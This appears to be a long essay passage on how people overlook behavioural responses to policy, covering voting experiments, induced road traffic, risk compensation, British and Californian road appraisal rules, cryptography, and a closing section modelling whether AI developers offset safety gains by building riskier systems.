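It is hard to show that people overlook a response when they judge a real policy, because nobody knows exactly what the policy will do. Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Eyster (2017), in *The demand for bad policy when voters underappreciate equilibrium effects*, got round this with two simple games. In each, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. The second game is the first with a tax of 1 point on cooperating and 4 points on defecting. One player's points are as follows (the game is the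 same for both):

| What the players do | Original game | Taxed game |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 9 | 8 |
| You cooperate, the other defects | 3 | 2 |
| You defect, the other cooperates | 11 | 7 |
| Both defect | 5 | 1 |

In the original game, defecting earns a player 2 points more than cooperating, whatever the other player does, so both defect and get 5 points each. In the taxed game, cooperating always earns 1 point more, so both should cooperate and get 8. If both kept defecting after the tax, each would fall from 5 points to 1. The estimated effect of the tax, assuming behaviour stays fixed, is therefore a loss of 4 points per player, while its actual effect, once both respond, is a gain of 3.

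Students at Berkeley and Brown played one of two games for five rounds, usually the original rather than the taxed one, and then voted on which to play for the next five. Of the 528 who voted, 53.6% chose the original game, which was the wrong choice in both theory and practice. After the vote, students in the taxed game earned an average of 7.74 points a round, compared with 5.90 in the original.

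Since coin tosses would have produced nearly the same vote, the result alone doesn't show why students chose badly. Their beliefs are more revealing. On average, they expected 44% of players to cooperate in the original game and 78% in the taxed one. Where a computer chose the game for students who had started with the original, the true figures were 16% and 92%. A student who makes the best choice in each game can expect to earn:

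original game (defecting) = 5 + 6 × share of others who cooperate

taxed game (cooperating) = 2 + 6 × share of others who cooperate

The students expected the tax to change behaviour, but by less than half as much as it did. This underestimate was enough to make the worse game look better. Based on their average beliefs, the original game is worth about 7.6 points and the taxed game 6.7, but the true figures give 6.0 and 7.5.

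The students reported their beliefs after voting, so some may have been justifying a choice they had already made. To test whether beliefs caused the votes, Dal Bó and colleagues ran another experiment with 192 students. Each student would play against a computer that copied how earlier students had behaved, and the student had to defect in the original game and cooperate in the taxed one. Before voting, a randomly chosen half saw real results from earlier groups in which 50% had cooperated in each game. The other half saw real results from groups in which 17% had cooperated in the original game and 83% in the taxed one. Among students who saw equal cooperation rates, 76% voted for the original game, compared with about 42% of the others, so beliefs about others' behaviour clearly affected the votes.

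Students made the error in both directions. Of those who began with the taxed game, exactly half voted to move to the original one, which pays more for every combination of choices but leads people to defect. If students had simply preferred the game they knew, nearly all of them would have stayed. People can therefore reject a helpful reform that looks costly, such as a congestion charge, and accept a harmful one that looks attractive, as may happen with a wider road.

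Some voters may even have failed to foresee their own behaviour. The researchers estimate that about a third did, though with a wide margin of error. Experience helped. In a group that voted before every round, support for the original game fell from 51% to 28% by the fifth vote, but cities seldom get to learn about freeways through quick, repeated trials.

### Making the reform look better

Nine years later, Ghidoni, Immordino and Roberti (2026) found a stronger preference for the worse game and tried to overcome it. In *A Remedy to the Demand for Bad Policy*, they gave 120 people in Valencia, Spain, the same choice between the original game and the taxed one, and only 27.5% voted for the tax.

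Another 120 people could vote for a reform that had no tax and rewarded anyone who cooperated alone. A lone cooperator would get 11 points and a lone defector 3, the reverse of the original game. Two cooperators would still get 9 each and two defectors 5. This reform won 70% of the vote. People who expected others to go on defecting had a selfish reason to support it, because they could cooperate and collect 11 points. Once everyone cooperates, though, each person gets only 9.

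The rise from 27.5% to 70% overstates the reward's own effect, because the second reform also removed the tax. Two players who kept defecting would each lose 4 points under the tax but nothing under the second reform, so the second reform looked harmless even on the assumption that behaviour wouldn't change. A third group voted on a reform that kept the tax and added a smaller reward, and 41.7% supported it. The increase from 27.5% to 41.7%, about 14 percentage points, is a fairer measure of the reward's effect.

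Among people who voted on the untaxed reform, forecasts of how many others would cooperate under it hardly predicted their votes. The design made a correct forecast less necessary. Ghidoni and colleagues compare it to the rule in some countries that gives registered organ donors priority if they need an organ. Under that rule, someone who doubts that others will register has more reason to register.

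*Equilibrium Neglect and Political Feasibility*, a survey of six American metropolitan areas, provides some evidence of the same error outside the laboratory. Respondents underestimated how much a congestion charge would reduce traffic, and the pessimists were more likely to oppose it. Support rose when the plan promised compensation if traffic stayed heavy.

### Do specialists make the same mistake?

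Engineers and doctors have more education than the average voter, and education seems to help. In *Cognitive Abilities and the Demand for Bad Policy*, Nunnari, Proto and Rustichini (2025) repeated the voting experiment with a representative sample of the British public. People with more education or higher scores on reasoning tests were more likely to support the beneficial reform. But able people were less willing to support it when told that the other players were less able, since they could understand the reform and still doubt that others would respond to it.

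Nunnari and colleagues also asked people to describe what would happen if Britain raised the minimum wage or cut immigration. People's scores on a test of whether they stop to check an intuitive answer predicted how many indirect effects they listed. Their skill at abstract puzzles did not, though it had strongly predicted votes in the game. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that a clever specialist may overlook a response because they don't stop to look for one.

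*Mental Models of the Stock Market* (Andre, Schirmer and Wohlfart, 2023) tested finance specialists on their own subject. It asked whether four-week-old good news about a company's profits meant that its shares would do better in future. Under standard theory it doesn't, because traders will have bought the shares when the news came out and pushed up the price, so a later buyer has to pay for the good news. About 70% of academic experts predicted no difference. Around 75% of financial advisers expected the shares to do better after good news, or worse after bad news, as did about half of the fund managers.

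Some of those predictions could be reasonable, because traders don't always react fully to news at once. Their explanations are better evidence. Most advisers, and 34% of the fund managers, reasoned from higher profits to higher returns without considering that the price had already risen. So working in finance doesn't by itself teach people to allow for how other traders respond.

Andre and colleagues then tried to correct the mistake among American households. Reminding people that others had traded on the news, and that the price had changed, made no difference. Explaining how the price change cancels the advantage reduced the share who made the mistake by 21 percentage points, and the effect was still there a few days later. If engineers are similar, asking them on a form to "consider user behaviour" may achieve very little unless they also have to work out how that behaviour changes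 the result.

In *Misperceptions of feedback in dynamic decision making* (1989), the management scientist John Sterman had people with technical training play a game that simulated an economy. Many players were MIT students of management and engineering, and others were scientists, economists or business executives. They had to order enough factory equipment to meet demand. Equipment makers need equipment too, so a large order adds to the demand that the player is trying to meet. Although players could see every number and knew how the economy worked, nearly all ordered too much and then too little, causing expensive booms and slumps.

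*Modeling Managerial Behavior* describes a second experiment, in which players ran the stages of a supply chain and again produced large swings in orders. Many players blamed erratic customers, but customer demand had risen once and then stayed level, and the swings came from the players' reactions to one another.

Practice and markets have only partly corrected such errors. *Boom, Bust, and Failures to Learn in Experimental Markets* reports that people managing a new product still did poorly after repeated attempts. In *Do Markets Mitigate Misperceptions of Feedback?*, people did better when researchers added markets in which prices could adjust, but they still fell well short of the best possible result.

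These games suggest that people with technical training and full information can still overlook how their own decisions will come back to affect them. But managing a simulated economy is different from predicting how drivers will use new brakes, and none of these experiments asked engineers to forecast responses to a safety fix in their own field. The experiments are therefore indirect evidence about the forecasts for highways and levees.

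### Methods that hold behaviour still

An analyst who expects people to respond can still leave the response out of a forecast, because many standard methods have no way to represent it. The simplest way to omit it is to treat behaviour as constant. The four-step traffic model does this when it uses the same table of trips with and without a road widening.

Testing a range of values for the constant doesn't solve the problem. Suppose people make 1,000 journeys a year on a dangerous road, each with a 10% chance of some minor damage, and a fix cuts that chance to 8%. The fixed-behaviour estimate is that damage will fall from 100 cases to 80, a saving of 20. A careful analyst who is unsure about the number of journeys might try 800 and 1,200:

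| Assumption | Cases without the fix | Cases with the fix | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 journeys either way | 80 | 64 | 16 |
| 1,000 journeys either way | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| 1,200 journeys either way | 120 | 96 | 24 |
| 1,000 without the fix, 1,200 with it | 100 | 96 | 4 |

The first three rows give a reassuring range of savings, from 16 to 24. But if the fix itself attracts 200 more journeys, the saving is only 4. The analyst has allowed for uncertainty about how much people travel, but has assumed that they travel the same amount with and without the fix. Varying that amount cannot show the effect of journeys that the fix adds.

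A second method is to draw the boundary of the system around the device. A study of the Davy lamp that covers only the lamp and the gas will correctly find that the gauze stops the flame from igniting the gas, but it will leave out the mine owner who opens a more dangerous pit in response. Such boundaries are useful, since nobody could design a lamp while modelling the whole coal trade, but it is a mistake to use the study's result to predict deaths in the mines.

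Software developers are especially used to working this way. They commonly treat code as a box with defined inputs and outputs, so that other people can use it without knowing what is inside. In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (2019), Andrew Selbst, danah boyd and colleagues argued that this habit hides the people around the software. One of their main examples is a tool that estimates how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. Its developers can check its scores against past records, but a judge may follow the scores, ignore them or follow them only for some defendants, so fair scores can still lead to unfair decisions.

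Selbst and colleagues call this a "framing trap". They use the term "ripple effect trap" for the failure to see that a new tool can change the behaviour and values of the organisation that adopts it. Their article is an argument illustrated with examples, so it doesn't show how often developers fall into either trap.

Bench tests deliberately hold behaviour constant to isolate the effect of the equipment. An engineer comparing two sets of brakes tests both from the same speed on the same surface. The resulting stopping distances are correct, but they can't show whether people will drive faster on the road with the better brakes.

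### What a blinded trial can't measure

Blinded trials, medicine's most trusted method, can also leave out the behavioural response. Participants don't know whether they have the real treatment, which keeps their hopes from affecting the results but also hides risk compensation, as in the placebo trials of PrEP.

Suppose a drug blocks 80% of infections, and 10% of unprotected people would catch the disease each year. If nobody in the trial changes their behaviour, 10% of the placebo group and 2% of the drug group become infected. If everyone takes twice as many risks because they hope they have the real drug, the figures are 20% and 4%. In both cases, the drug group has 80% fewer infections. But if only the people taking the drug double their risks after it goes on sale, 4% of them become infected, compared with 10% of people without it, so the real reduction is 60%.

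Blinding doesn't remove every behavioural response, because people who don't know what they have been given can still react to any effect they feel, as Autier's first sunscreen trial suggests. A drug that prevents an infection has no effect they can feel, so the response depends almost entirely on knowing that they are protected.

Researchers can measure the behavioural response with an open, or unblinded, trial such as PROUD. An open trial is worse at separating the drug's biological effect from changes in behaviour, so it works best alongside a blinded trial. The most direct test would be to tell some people on a placebo that they were protected and see what they did, but this would be dangerous and unethical.

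### When leaving it out is reasonable

A fixed-behaviour estimate can be sensible because other engineers can repeat a brake test and find mistakes in it. A guess about how drivers will feel in five years is much harder to check. The estimate also helps locate a fault later. Christensen and colleagues could tell modelling errors from rebound in Illinois because they examined the two separately.

Including speculation in the calculation is also risky. Anyone who dislikes a fix can say that it will make people careless, and nobody can prove them wrong before the fix is in use. In *The Rhetoric of Reaction* (1991), Albert Hirschman described a standard argument against reform, which he called the "perversity thesis": the claim that a reform will produce the opposite of its intended effect. The claim is sometimes true, but it is easy to make without evidence. The warnings about masks in 2020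 show the harm that can result when officials believe it too readily.

It is reasonable to start by estimating a fix's effect as if behaviour will stay the same, and often to give that estimate more weight than a vague worry about how people will respond. The error is to present this estimate as a forecast. A planner may know that the model assumes a fixed number of trips, but the council that reads "this will cut delays by 20%" does not.

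An analyst who has no good estimate of the response can still work out how large it would have to be to cancel the benefit. If a fix cuts the probability of harm by a fraction p, exposure has to grow by

p / (1 − p)

before harm returns to its old level. For a fix that cuts the probability by 20%, that is growth of 25%, which is quite plausible for a popular new road. For one that cuts it by 80%, exposure would have to grow by 400%, and a critic who expects a backfire should have to explain where all those extra people will come from.

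## Which institutions reward leaving it out, and what has made some change?

A modest behavioural response can turn a good project into a poor one, so people who want to build have a reason to leave it out. Suppose a wider road would save 1,000 drivers ten minutes a day each, and its cost is equivalent to 6,000 minutes a day. The net gain seems to be 4,000 minutes a day. Now suppose the road attracts 100 more drivers, and the extra traffic cuts the saving to seven minutes each. The original drivers then save 7,000 minutes. British analysts credit new drivers with half the saving on average, because some of them barely find the trip worth making, and that adds 350 minutes. The 10% increase in traffic therefore cuts the net gain by about two-thirds, to 1,350 minutes.

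These figures are invented, but models of real schemes give similar results. In *Impact of Induced Demand on Benefits*, a paper for Britain's Department for Transport, Goodwin (2026) recalls tests of road schemes in cities such as Cardiff, Belfast and Leeds. In congested towns, small increases in traffic greatly reduced the schemes' benefits.

### Agencies that judge their own projects

A road's promoters often commission its traffic forecast, and in Britain the consultants who run traffic models mostly work for scheme promoters. Goodwin cites a 2023 panel he sat on, which warned of a potential conflict of interest when the same body appraises and promotes a road.

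The way agencies measure success can also discourage them from looking for behavioural responses. For over fifty years, American planners judged road projects mainly by "level of service", a grade for how freely traffic moves. In Streetsblog San Francisco's interview *Freeway Expansion = Additional Driving*, Susan Handy and her colleagues point out that most widenings improve this grade at first, even after allowing for induced travel. Agencies therefore had little reason to estimate induced travel.

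Funding decisions can reward the omission more directly. California's transport department, Caltrans, maintains a tool for comparing a project's benefits and costs, but analysts have to add induced travel by hand. Volker, Kim and Hosseinzade (2026), in *Exploring the Integration of Induced Travel into Cal-B/C*, tried several ways of doing this for the Yolo 80 highway project. Eight scenarios gave a lower ratio of benefits to costs than the one submitted to the state's transport commission, and four gave a negative ratio, meaning that the project would do more harm than good even if it were free. Neither Caltrans nor the commission rigorously checks how analysts have handled induced travel, although the ratio can decide whether a project is funded.

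Jeanie Ward-Waller, a former Caltrans executive, alleges that the department removed her for questioning the legality of two projects on Interstate 80 (Newton, 2026, *Former Caltrans Executive's Whistleblower Lawsuit Puts Agency's Highway-Widening Culture on Trial*). Former Caltrans leaders deny that her objections had anything to do with her removal.

### When someone else pays, or pays later

Bus and rail planners rarely overlook induced travel. Goodwin notes that hardly anyone in public transport doubts that better services attract passengers, and that a 2004 review of public transport demand drew on around 600 sources. New passengers pay fares to the operator, while new drivers on a free road pay no toll and impose delays and pollution on other people. The contrast suggests that forecasters count a response more readily when their employer gains from it, although extra passengers also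 do less harm than extra cars, so there is less to argue about.

Divided responsibility can have the same effect. In California, cities and counties decide what people may build behind a levee, but the state may have to pay if the levee fails. After a levee on the Yuba River gave way in 1986, an appeal court held the state liable in *Paterno v. State of California* (2003). The legislature responded in 2007 with a law that can make a city or county share the cost of flood damage if it unreasonably approved new development behind a state levee.

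Similarly, road planners sometimes say that a road will "unlock" new housing but attribute the residents' driving to the local plan that called for the houses. Goodwin considers this inconsistent, since it can count the development as a benefit of the road without counting the traffic against it.

Officials can easily miss slow responses because they evaluate a project too early or only once. The British committee that investigated induced traffic in 1994 concluded that such traffic may double between the first and fifth years after a road opens. National Highways, which runs England's main roads, used to evaluate schemes after one year and again after five. It has replaced both with a single evaluation after three years, because the first-year data were often too limited and it didn't want to wait five years for results. Those are sensible reasons, but a single evaluation can't show whether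 traffic is still increasing.

### Forecasts written to win approval

Bent Flyvbjerg uses the term *strategic misrepresentation* for forecasts that people deliberately distort to get a project approved. This differs from optimism, where the planner believes the forecast. Flyvbjerg attributes misrepresentation mainly to competition for money. If several cities want a railway grant that only one can have, the city with the most honest passenger forecast may well lose.

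Railways can fall short of their forecasts even when nobody lied. Suppose every city makes an honest forecast for its proposed railway, some too high and some too low, and the government funds the most promising projects. The funded projects will tend to be those whose forecasts were too high, so the railways that get built will disappoint on average. Forecasters' own accounts are better evidence of lying. The American planning scholar Martin Wachs reported in 1990 that planners and engineers had told him they had revised forecasts until their superiors were satisfied. Such accounts show that deliberate distortion happens, but not how often.

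The history of British road forecasting shows how hard it can be to establish a motive. The Ministry of Transport knew about induced traffic by 1938, when a study it commissioned described the "remarkable manner in which new roads create new traffic". When the Great West Road out of London opened in 1925, it immediately carried four and a half times as many vehicles as the old route, yet traffic on the old route did not fall. According to the ministry's 1968 manual, the extra traffic on large schemes was often 5% to 25% on top of the normal forecast.

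Then, in the late 1970s, the ministry decided that new capacity made no material difference to the amount of traffic, except in a few cases such as new estuary crossings. Goodwin knows of no published evidence for this decision and has not been able to find out why the ministry made it. People have suggested to him that it made modelling simpler, or that it strengthened the case for roads the ministry thought essential, and only the second reason would make it strategic misrepresentation.

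Whatever the motive, outsiders lost a way of correcting the mistake in 1980, when the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled that objectors at a road inquiry could not challenge the official traffic forecasts. The reason was, in effect, that the forecasts were government policy.

### How risk compensation became a political argument

In road safety, part of the incentive to ignore behavioural responses came from opponents of regulation, who talked about them most. After Peltzman's 1975 study, they could argue against safety rules in general on the grounds that drivers would cancel the benefit by taking more risks.

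At its best, their case is strong. A government that makes people buy safety equipment should consider how they behave once they have it, which a crash test can't measure. If drivers do become more reckless, some of the harm falls on pedestrians.

Many safety specialists had good reasons to resist the idea of risk compensation. William Haddon, the doctor who became the first head of the federal road safety programme in 1966, argued that decades of telling drivers to be careful had achieved little, and that it was better to build cars and roads that protected people however they behaved. To specialists with that history, risk compensation must have sounded like a return to blaming drivers. It also seemed to imply that engineering was futile, even though crash data showed that the regulated cars were saving thousands of lives. Delaying safety rules until someone proved that drivers would not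 respond to them could have led to many more deaths.

As a result, some professionals rejected the whole subject. According to a column in the safety magazine ISHN, many of them "ignore or deny" risk compensation because they find it "extremely repugnant" to think that protective equipment might encourage risky behaviour. That is one columnist's impression, but the column also shows how easily each side could find support.

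A column by one of the people who ran a 1987 experiment describes how 56 people drove a go-kart round a clay track. Those who wore a seat belt throughout drove no faster than those who never wore one, but people who started without a belt and then buckled up drove faster than those who had worn one all along. A sceptic of risk compensation could cite the first result, and a believer could cite the second. The columnist concludes that people do take more risks when protected, but not enough to cancel the benefit of the protection. For example, American football players take more physical risks in helmets and pads, yet suffer far fewer injuries than they would without them.

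This middle position was hard to hold in a political fight, which tended to be about whether people respond at all. Eventually a court required regulators to justify their view of how people would respond. In 1981, under President Reagan, the road safety agency NHTSA withdrew a rule that would have required airbags or automatic seat belts. Most manufacturers were planning belts that people could detach, and the agency doubted that enough people would leave them attached. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court overturned the decision because the agency had not considered simply requiring airbags and had not allowed for inertia. An automatic belt goes on protecting people until somebody disconnects it. Regulators could still use a behavioural response as a reason to drop a rule if they met the Court's requirement.

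### What changed in Britain

By 1989 the British government was planning a much larger road programme, still assuming that new roads don't create traffic. It asked the Standing Advisory Committee on Trunk Road Assessment (SACTRA) to examine the evidence. The committee, which included Goodwin, compared traffic counts, driver surveys, economic studies and tests of existing models. Each method had weaknesses, but the results consistently indicated that new roads can create traffic. In its 1994 report, the committee rejected the practice of ignoring this induced traffic, and the department accepted most of its recommendations.

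The resulting guidance has reversed the burden of proof. Under the Department for Transport's *TAG Unit M2.1 Variable Demand Modelling* (2024), analysts should estimate how demand responds unless they have a compelling reason not to. They have to do this for the future without the road as well as with it, or they will exaggerate the congestion the road is meant to relieve.

An analyst may be able to assume fixed demand in two situations:

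- The scheme is modest in size or cost, generally under £5 million, and has only a modest effect on travel costs.
- The area would have no congestion 10 to 15 years after opening even without the scheme, and the scheme would not noticeably affect people's travel choices.

The analyst still has to justify the exemption with numbers. If a suitable model exists, allowing for the response should change the scheme's benefits by no more than 10% in the opening year and 15% in the later year. The imaginary road at the start of this section would not qualify, because allowing for the response cut its benefits by more than a quarter, from 10,000 minutes to 7,350.

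The department revised the unit in December 2025, according to the web page *TAG unit M2-1 variable demand modelling* (2020). Five months later, Goodwin supported the unit's principle that even small schemes need some allowance for induced traffic, but objected that modellers still assume total freight traffic is fixed. He called this assumption untenable, given the amount of evidence that haulage firms respond to better roads.

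Britain also began to check what happened after roads opened, but for more than twenty years it used a poor method. From about 2002, National Highways looked for induced traffic by comparing the traffic on a new road with the forecast. Suppose a road carries 100 vehicles before it is improved and is forecast to carry 120 afterwards, but carries only 110. This method would detect no induced traffic. But if traffic on similar, unimproved roads grew only from 100 to 103, the improvement probably attracted about seven vehicles, and the forecast was too high because it overestimated general traffic growth.

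National forecasts were too high throughout this period, so the method hid induced traffic, and National Highways reported that most schemes showed no sign of it. In the early 1990s, when traffic on new roads was above forecast, the department had argued that the national forecasts were too low and that the comparison needed adjusting. Nobody made the corresponding adjustment once the national forecasts were too high, and both choices made induced traffic look smaller.

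In 2017, critics led by Lynn Sloman published a better evaluation, which compared improved roads with similar unimproved ones. They found about as much induced traffic as SACTRA had, or more. National Highways adopted essentially the same method in 2024. But nearly all the evaluations it released in February 2026 still used the old method, and Goodwin wants it to recalculate the results for around 100 schemes.

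### California's calculator

California made its change by law. In line with a 2013 act, SB 743, Caltrans replaced level of service with the total amount of driving as its main measure of a highway project's effect on transport, as *Updating the Induced Travel Calculator* (Volker and Handy, 2022) describes. The California Environmental Quality Act (CEQA) requires agencies to disclose a project's significant environmental effects and reduce them where feasible, so they now have to estimate the induced travel from a highway widening.

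In its 2020 framework, backed by an expert panel, Caltrans recommended the calculator that Volker, Handy and their colleagues built at the University of California, Davis. The calculator assumes an elasticity of 1.0 for interstates and 0.75 for other major highways. An agency can use a traffic model instead if the model passes a checklist and its result is within 20% of the calculator's. If the model fails the checklist, the agency should use the calculator, alone or as a benchmark for adjusting the model's results.

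The calculator still had official backing in 2026. Caltrans' *Transportation Analysis Framework Second Edition* (2024) applies it in 37 counties but not in 21 rural ones. The calculator now includes traffic and road data up to 2024, and projects that have not finished their analysis must use the newest year's data, according to Caltrans' *Data Updates in the NCST California Induced Travel Calculator 2022-2024*.

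Caltrans' *Q&A* (2025) responds to many objections to the second edition from transport agencies and other commenters. Some said the calculator did not account for local conditions and often gave "overly conservative" results. Others called the 20% limit arbitrary. They thought it effectively forced everyone to use the calculator, since a locally adjusted model whose results differed from the calculator's would need special evidence. They considered it unrealistic to expect an academic study explaining why one particular road was different. Agencies also worried about the cost of offsetting the extra driving, for instance by paying for bus services or housing near jobs.

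Caltrans replied that the 20% range reflects the spread of estimates in published research, and that it does not forbid models that fall outside it. The complaint about local conditions has some force, and Caltrans accepts in a research note that induced travel in a particular region will differ from the average. But the existing models would probably be a worse guide. Volker and Handy (2025), in *Review of the Travel Demand Model Benchmarking Method*, report that no model in use in California is sensitive enough to a single project's effect on land use. They also found that one of the first attempts to adjust a model to the calculator, for an express lane on Interstate 680, still produced estimates 32% to 54% lower than the calculator's.

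Other commenters thought Caltrans was too lenient. It lets agencies reduce the elasticity for interstates by 29% to exclude trucks, because the state's rules define the relevant driving as car travel. If 20 new lane-miles would induce 100 million vehicle-miles a year, the official figure becomes 71 million. Caltrans took the 29% from the top of Duranton and Turner's range for commercial driving's share of new traffic. The trucks will still be on the road, so the official figure understates how much traffic to expect.

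One commenter pointed out that agencies can use bus services to offset a widening's induced travel, although Duranton and Turner found no evidence that more buses reduced traffic on interstates, where other drivers can take the space that bus passengers free up. Caltrans answered that the passage in its framework was about the calculator's sensitivity to context and did not imply that transit fails to reduce driving. Even so, an agency could correctly count the extra driving caused by a wider road, then ignore the same behavioural response when buses free up space.

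Nobody has yet compared the calculator's predictions with the results of projects that relied on it. As of September 2025, none of those projects had been built. The calculator's elasticities come from studies of real traffic, but this doesn't show how well it predicts the effect of a particular widening.

The legal duty also has limits. CEQA's guidelines let agencies choose how to measure a road project's effects on transport, although Caltrans uses the amount of driving for state highways. An agency can also approve a project despite unavoidable harm if it explains why the benefits outweigh that harm.

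In 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1087, which ties transport spending more closely to regional climate plans (Newton, *Newsom Signs Bill to Better Align California Transportation Spending With Climate Goals*, 2026). Meanwhile, Streetsblog California's *No on Prop. 45* (2026) urged voters to reject a ballot measure that it said would "roll out the red carpet" for the kind of highway projects CEQA was meant to prevent. Defazio-Farrell argued in *Prop 45 Isn't Just a Highway Measure* (2026) that the measure would also speed up railways, housing and clean energy.

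### Assume the enemy knows the system

Computer security inherited a rule about behavioural responses from military cryptography. In 1883 the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that an army's cipher system should remain safe even if it fell into enemy hands. Only the key, a short secret such as a word or number, should need protecting. An army can change a key in minutes after a capture, but replacing every cipher machine might take years. The mathematician Claude Shannon adopted the same assumption, that "the enemy knows the system", in his 1949 paper *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems*.

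Kerckhoffs's rule changes what counts as a successful test. If nobody breaks a secret cipher, that may only mean that nobody has worked out the method yet, and the protection could vanish once an attacker does. A designer who follows the rule publishes the method, invites experts to attack it and counts only the protection that survives. The designer's estimate of the cipher's security then already includes much of the opponent's response.

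The American encryption standard of 1977 used 56-bit keys, which allowed about 72 quadrillion possible keys. Because the method was public, critics could work out the cost of trying them all, and they warned early on that the key was too short. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a key in 56 hours. NIST, the government's standards institute, was already running an open competition for a replacement, in which cryptographers attacked one another's designs.

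Kerckhoffs's rule covers people who try to defeat a defence, but not the people it protects. Security specialists had planned for attackers' responses for over a century, but were slow to consider how users would respond. For years, many organisations made staff change their passwords every few months so that a stolen one would soon stop working, and many people just made a small change to the old password. In 2010 Yinqian Zhang, Fabian Monrose and Michael Reiter showed that, for about 41% of the accounts they studied, someone who knew an old password could work out a later one within seconds. In 2017 NIST advised against routine password changes.

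### What the reforms have in common

The three reforms share some features, but none has all of them in full:

| | Outside body with authority | Standard number or test | Duty to use it | Measurement afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British roads | Partly. SACTRA could only advise, and wrote no more reports after 1999 | Yes for personal travel, no for freight | Official guidance, not a statute | Since 2002, but with a flawed method until 2024 |
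| Californian highways | Partly. The legislature and outside experts shaped the rules, but Caltrans applies them to its own roads | Yes, in 37 counties | Yes in environmental reviews, no automatic allowance in funding calculations | None yet for projects that used the calculator |
| Cryptography | Yes for the US government, through NIST | Yes, an opponent who knows everything except the key | Binding on US federal agencies, voluntary for many companies | Yes, because researchers and criminals keep attacking |

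All three have a standard test more fully than they have any other feature. The test probably helps because it makes an omission visible. Before 1994, a British objector had to prove that a road would attract traffic, but now the promoter has to explain why the forecast leaves that traffic out. Cryptography is strongest on measurement, because anyone who can read the message can tell that the cipher is broken, and road agencies are weakest, because induced traffic looks like any other traffic.

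These cases can't prove that the features caused the change, because they were chosen because something changed. Fields that have some of the features but still have the problem provide a partial check. NHTSA uses a standard number for the rebound effect in its rules, but no outside body sets it, and it has changed with the party in power. England measures antibiotic use and resistance carefully, but measurement alone has not stopped resistant infections from rising. American flood insurance has a federal agency, a standard flood and binding building rules, but those rules may no longer apply once a levee meets the standard, which is when people have most reason to build behind it.

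## Do AI developers take more risks when safety improves?

Mine owners used the Davy lamp to open pits that would have been too dangerous without it. Similarly, an AI company that gets better at making its models safe may build a more powerful one, or release one it would otherwise have withheld. Peltzman thought drivers had offset nearly all the benefit of safer cars by taking more risks. In theory, an AI company could take on so much extra risk that the overall danger is greater than before its safety methods improved.

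### A lab that decides how far to go

A simple economic model, which AI safety researchers have discussed since 2024, shows how this could happen. A single lab decides how capable a system to deploy, and the system then either works or causes a catastrophe that ends humanity. C is the system's capability, in units of what the lab gains from it if all goes well. S is the amount of safety work that people outside the lab have already done. The chance of survival is

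survival = e^(−C/S)

where e is about 2.718. Survival is certain at C = 0, becomes less likely as the lab goes further, and becomes more likely with more safety work. If humanity survives, the lab's payoff is C + k, where k is the value it places on life without the system, counting the catastrophe as zero. Its expected payoff is therefore

e^(−C/S) × (C + k)

The payoff is highest where its derivative with respect to C is zero:

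e^(−C/S) × [1 − (C + k)/S] = 0

C = S − k

If S is smaller than k, the lab does best to keep capability at C = 0. Otherwise, it adds capability until the gain from another unit would be offset by the lower chance of survival. Safety work makes each unit less dangerous, so the lab adds more capability before stopping.

Suppose k = 1. With S = 1, the lab deploys nothing dangerous and survival is certain. With S = 2, it chooses C = 1, and the chance of survival is 61%. Doubling the safety work to S = 4 leads the lab to triple the capability it deploys, to C = 3, and the chance of survival falls to 47%.

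If the lab had stayed at C = 1, that extra safety work would have cut the chance of catastrophe from 39% to 22%. Instead the chance rises to 53%, an offset of about 178%. The lab is still better off by its own reckoning, since its expected payoff rises from 1.2 to 1.9. But the added risk also falls on everyone else, who had no say in the choice.

The result depends on k. If the lab thinks life without AI is as bad as the catastrophe, k is zero and the chance of survival stays at 37% however much safety work anyone does, so the offset is exactly 100%. Most people presumably prefer life without AI to extinction, which makes k positive and produces the backfire.

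### When there is nothing more to gain

The lab in this model always wants more capability, but in practice the gains usually run out. If aeroplanes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' prototypes, hardly anyone would fly, and fewer people would die in crashes than do now. Early improvements in safety probably increased deaths by making flying worthwhile. But airlines gain very little from flying recklessly, so once air travel was common, further improvements made it much safer.

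Suppose the AI lab likewise gains nothing from going beyond C = 3, perhaps because a bigger system would cost too much to run. The limit makes no difference until S reaches 4. After that, the lab can't use more safety work to increase capability, so all the extra work goes into reducing risk. The last column of the table shows a lab that goes straight to the limit regardless of the danger.

| Safety work (S) | Survival with no limit on C | Survival with C limited to 3 | Survival if the lab always chooses C = 3 |
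|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 5% |
| 2 | 61% | 61% | 22% |
| 4 | 47% | 47% | 47% |
| 10 | 41% | 74% | 74% |

With the limit, the chance of survival first falls and then rises as safety work increases. Safety work has to triple, from 2 to 6, before the chance returns to 61%.

The last column shows the main objection to applying the model to AI, which readers raised soon after the model appeared. If developers are already going as fast as they can, they can't offset safety work by speeding up, so any increase in S makes survival more likely. The economist who proposed the model agreed that AI developers were not holding back much in 2024, but thought this could well change as systems became more dangerous.

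The model also assumes that the lab responds at once. A real lab may need months or years to build a more capable system, and the world is safer in the meantime. The model further assumes that safety work helps as much with very powerful systems as with modest ones. A technique that works only on modest systems would give the lab less reason to build a powerful one.

In this model, the lab also knows exactly how safe its system is. Suppose S is 2 but the lab believes it is 4. It will choose C = 3, and the chance of survival will be 22% instead of 61%. Overselling a safety technique could therefore do a lot of harm, even if the technique works.

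### Competing the safety away

Competition gives companies another reason to use safety improvements to build more capable systems. Robert Trager, Paolo Bova, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Eoghan Stafford and Allan Dafoe studied this in a 2022 working paper. In their model, companies can accept more risk to get better performance, which helps them beat their rivals. After a safety breakthrough, they could all keep the same performance with less risk. But each can also now accept the added risk of a more powerful system, and will lose ground if only its rivals build one. In the end they may all have better systems and face as much risk as before.

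The benefit of a small safety breakthrough can disappear entirely in this way. A large one keeps some of its benefit because companies eventually reach what Modeling Cooperation calls a performance boundary, where further performance gains cost too much to be worth pursuing. This boundary limits how far companies go, as the limit of C = 3 does in the single-lab model. Oddly, this makes a small safety improvement most useful to companies that care little about safety, since they are probably at the boundary already.

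In this model, a safety improvement can backfire only if it works at every level of performance, which the single-lab model also assumes, and the contest between companies follows a particular mathematical rule. Modeling Cooperation considers it highly unlikely that both conditions would hold in practice.

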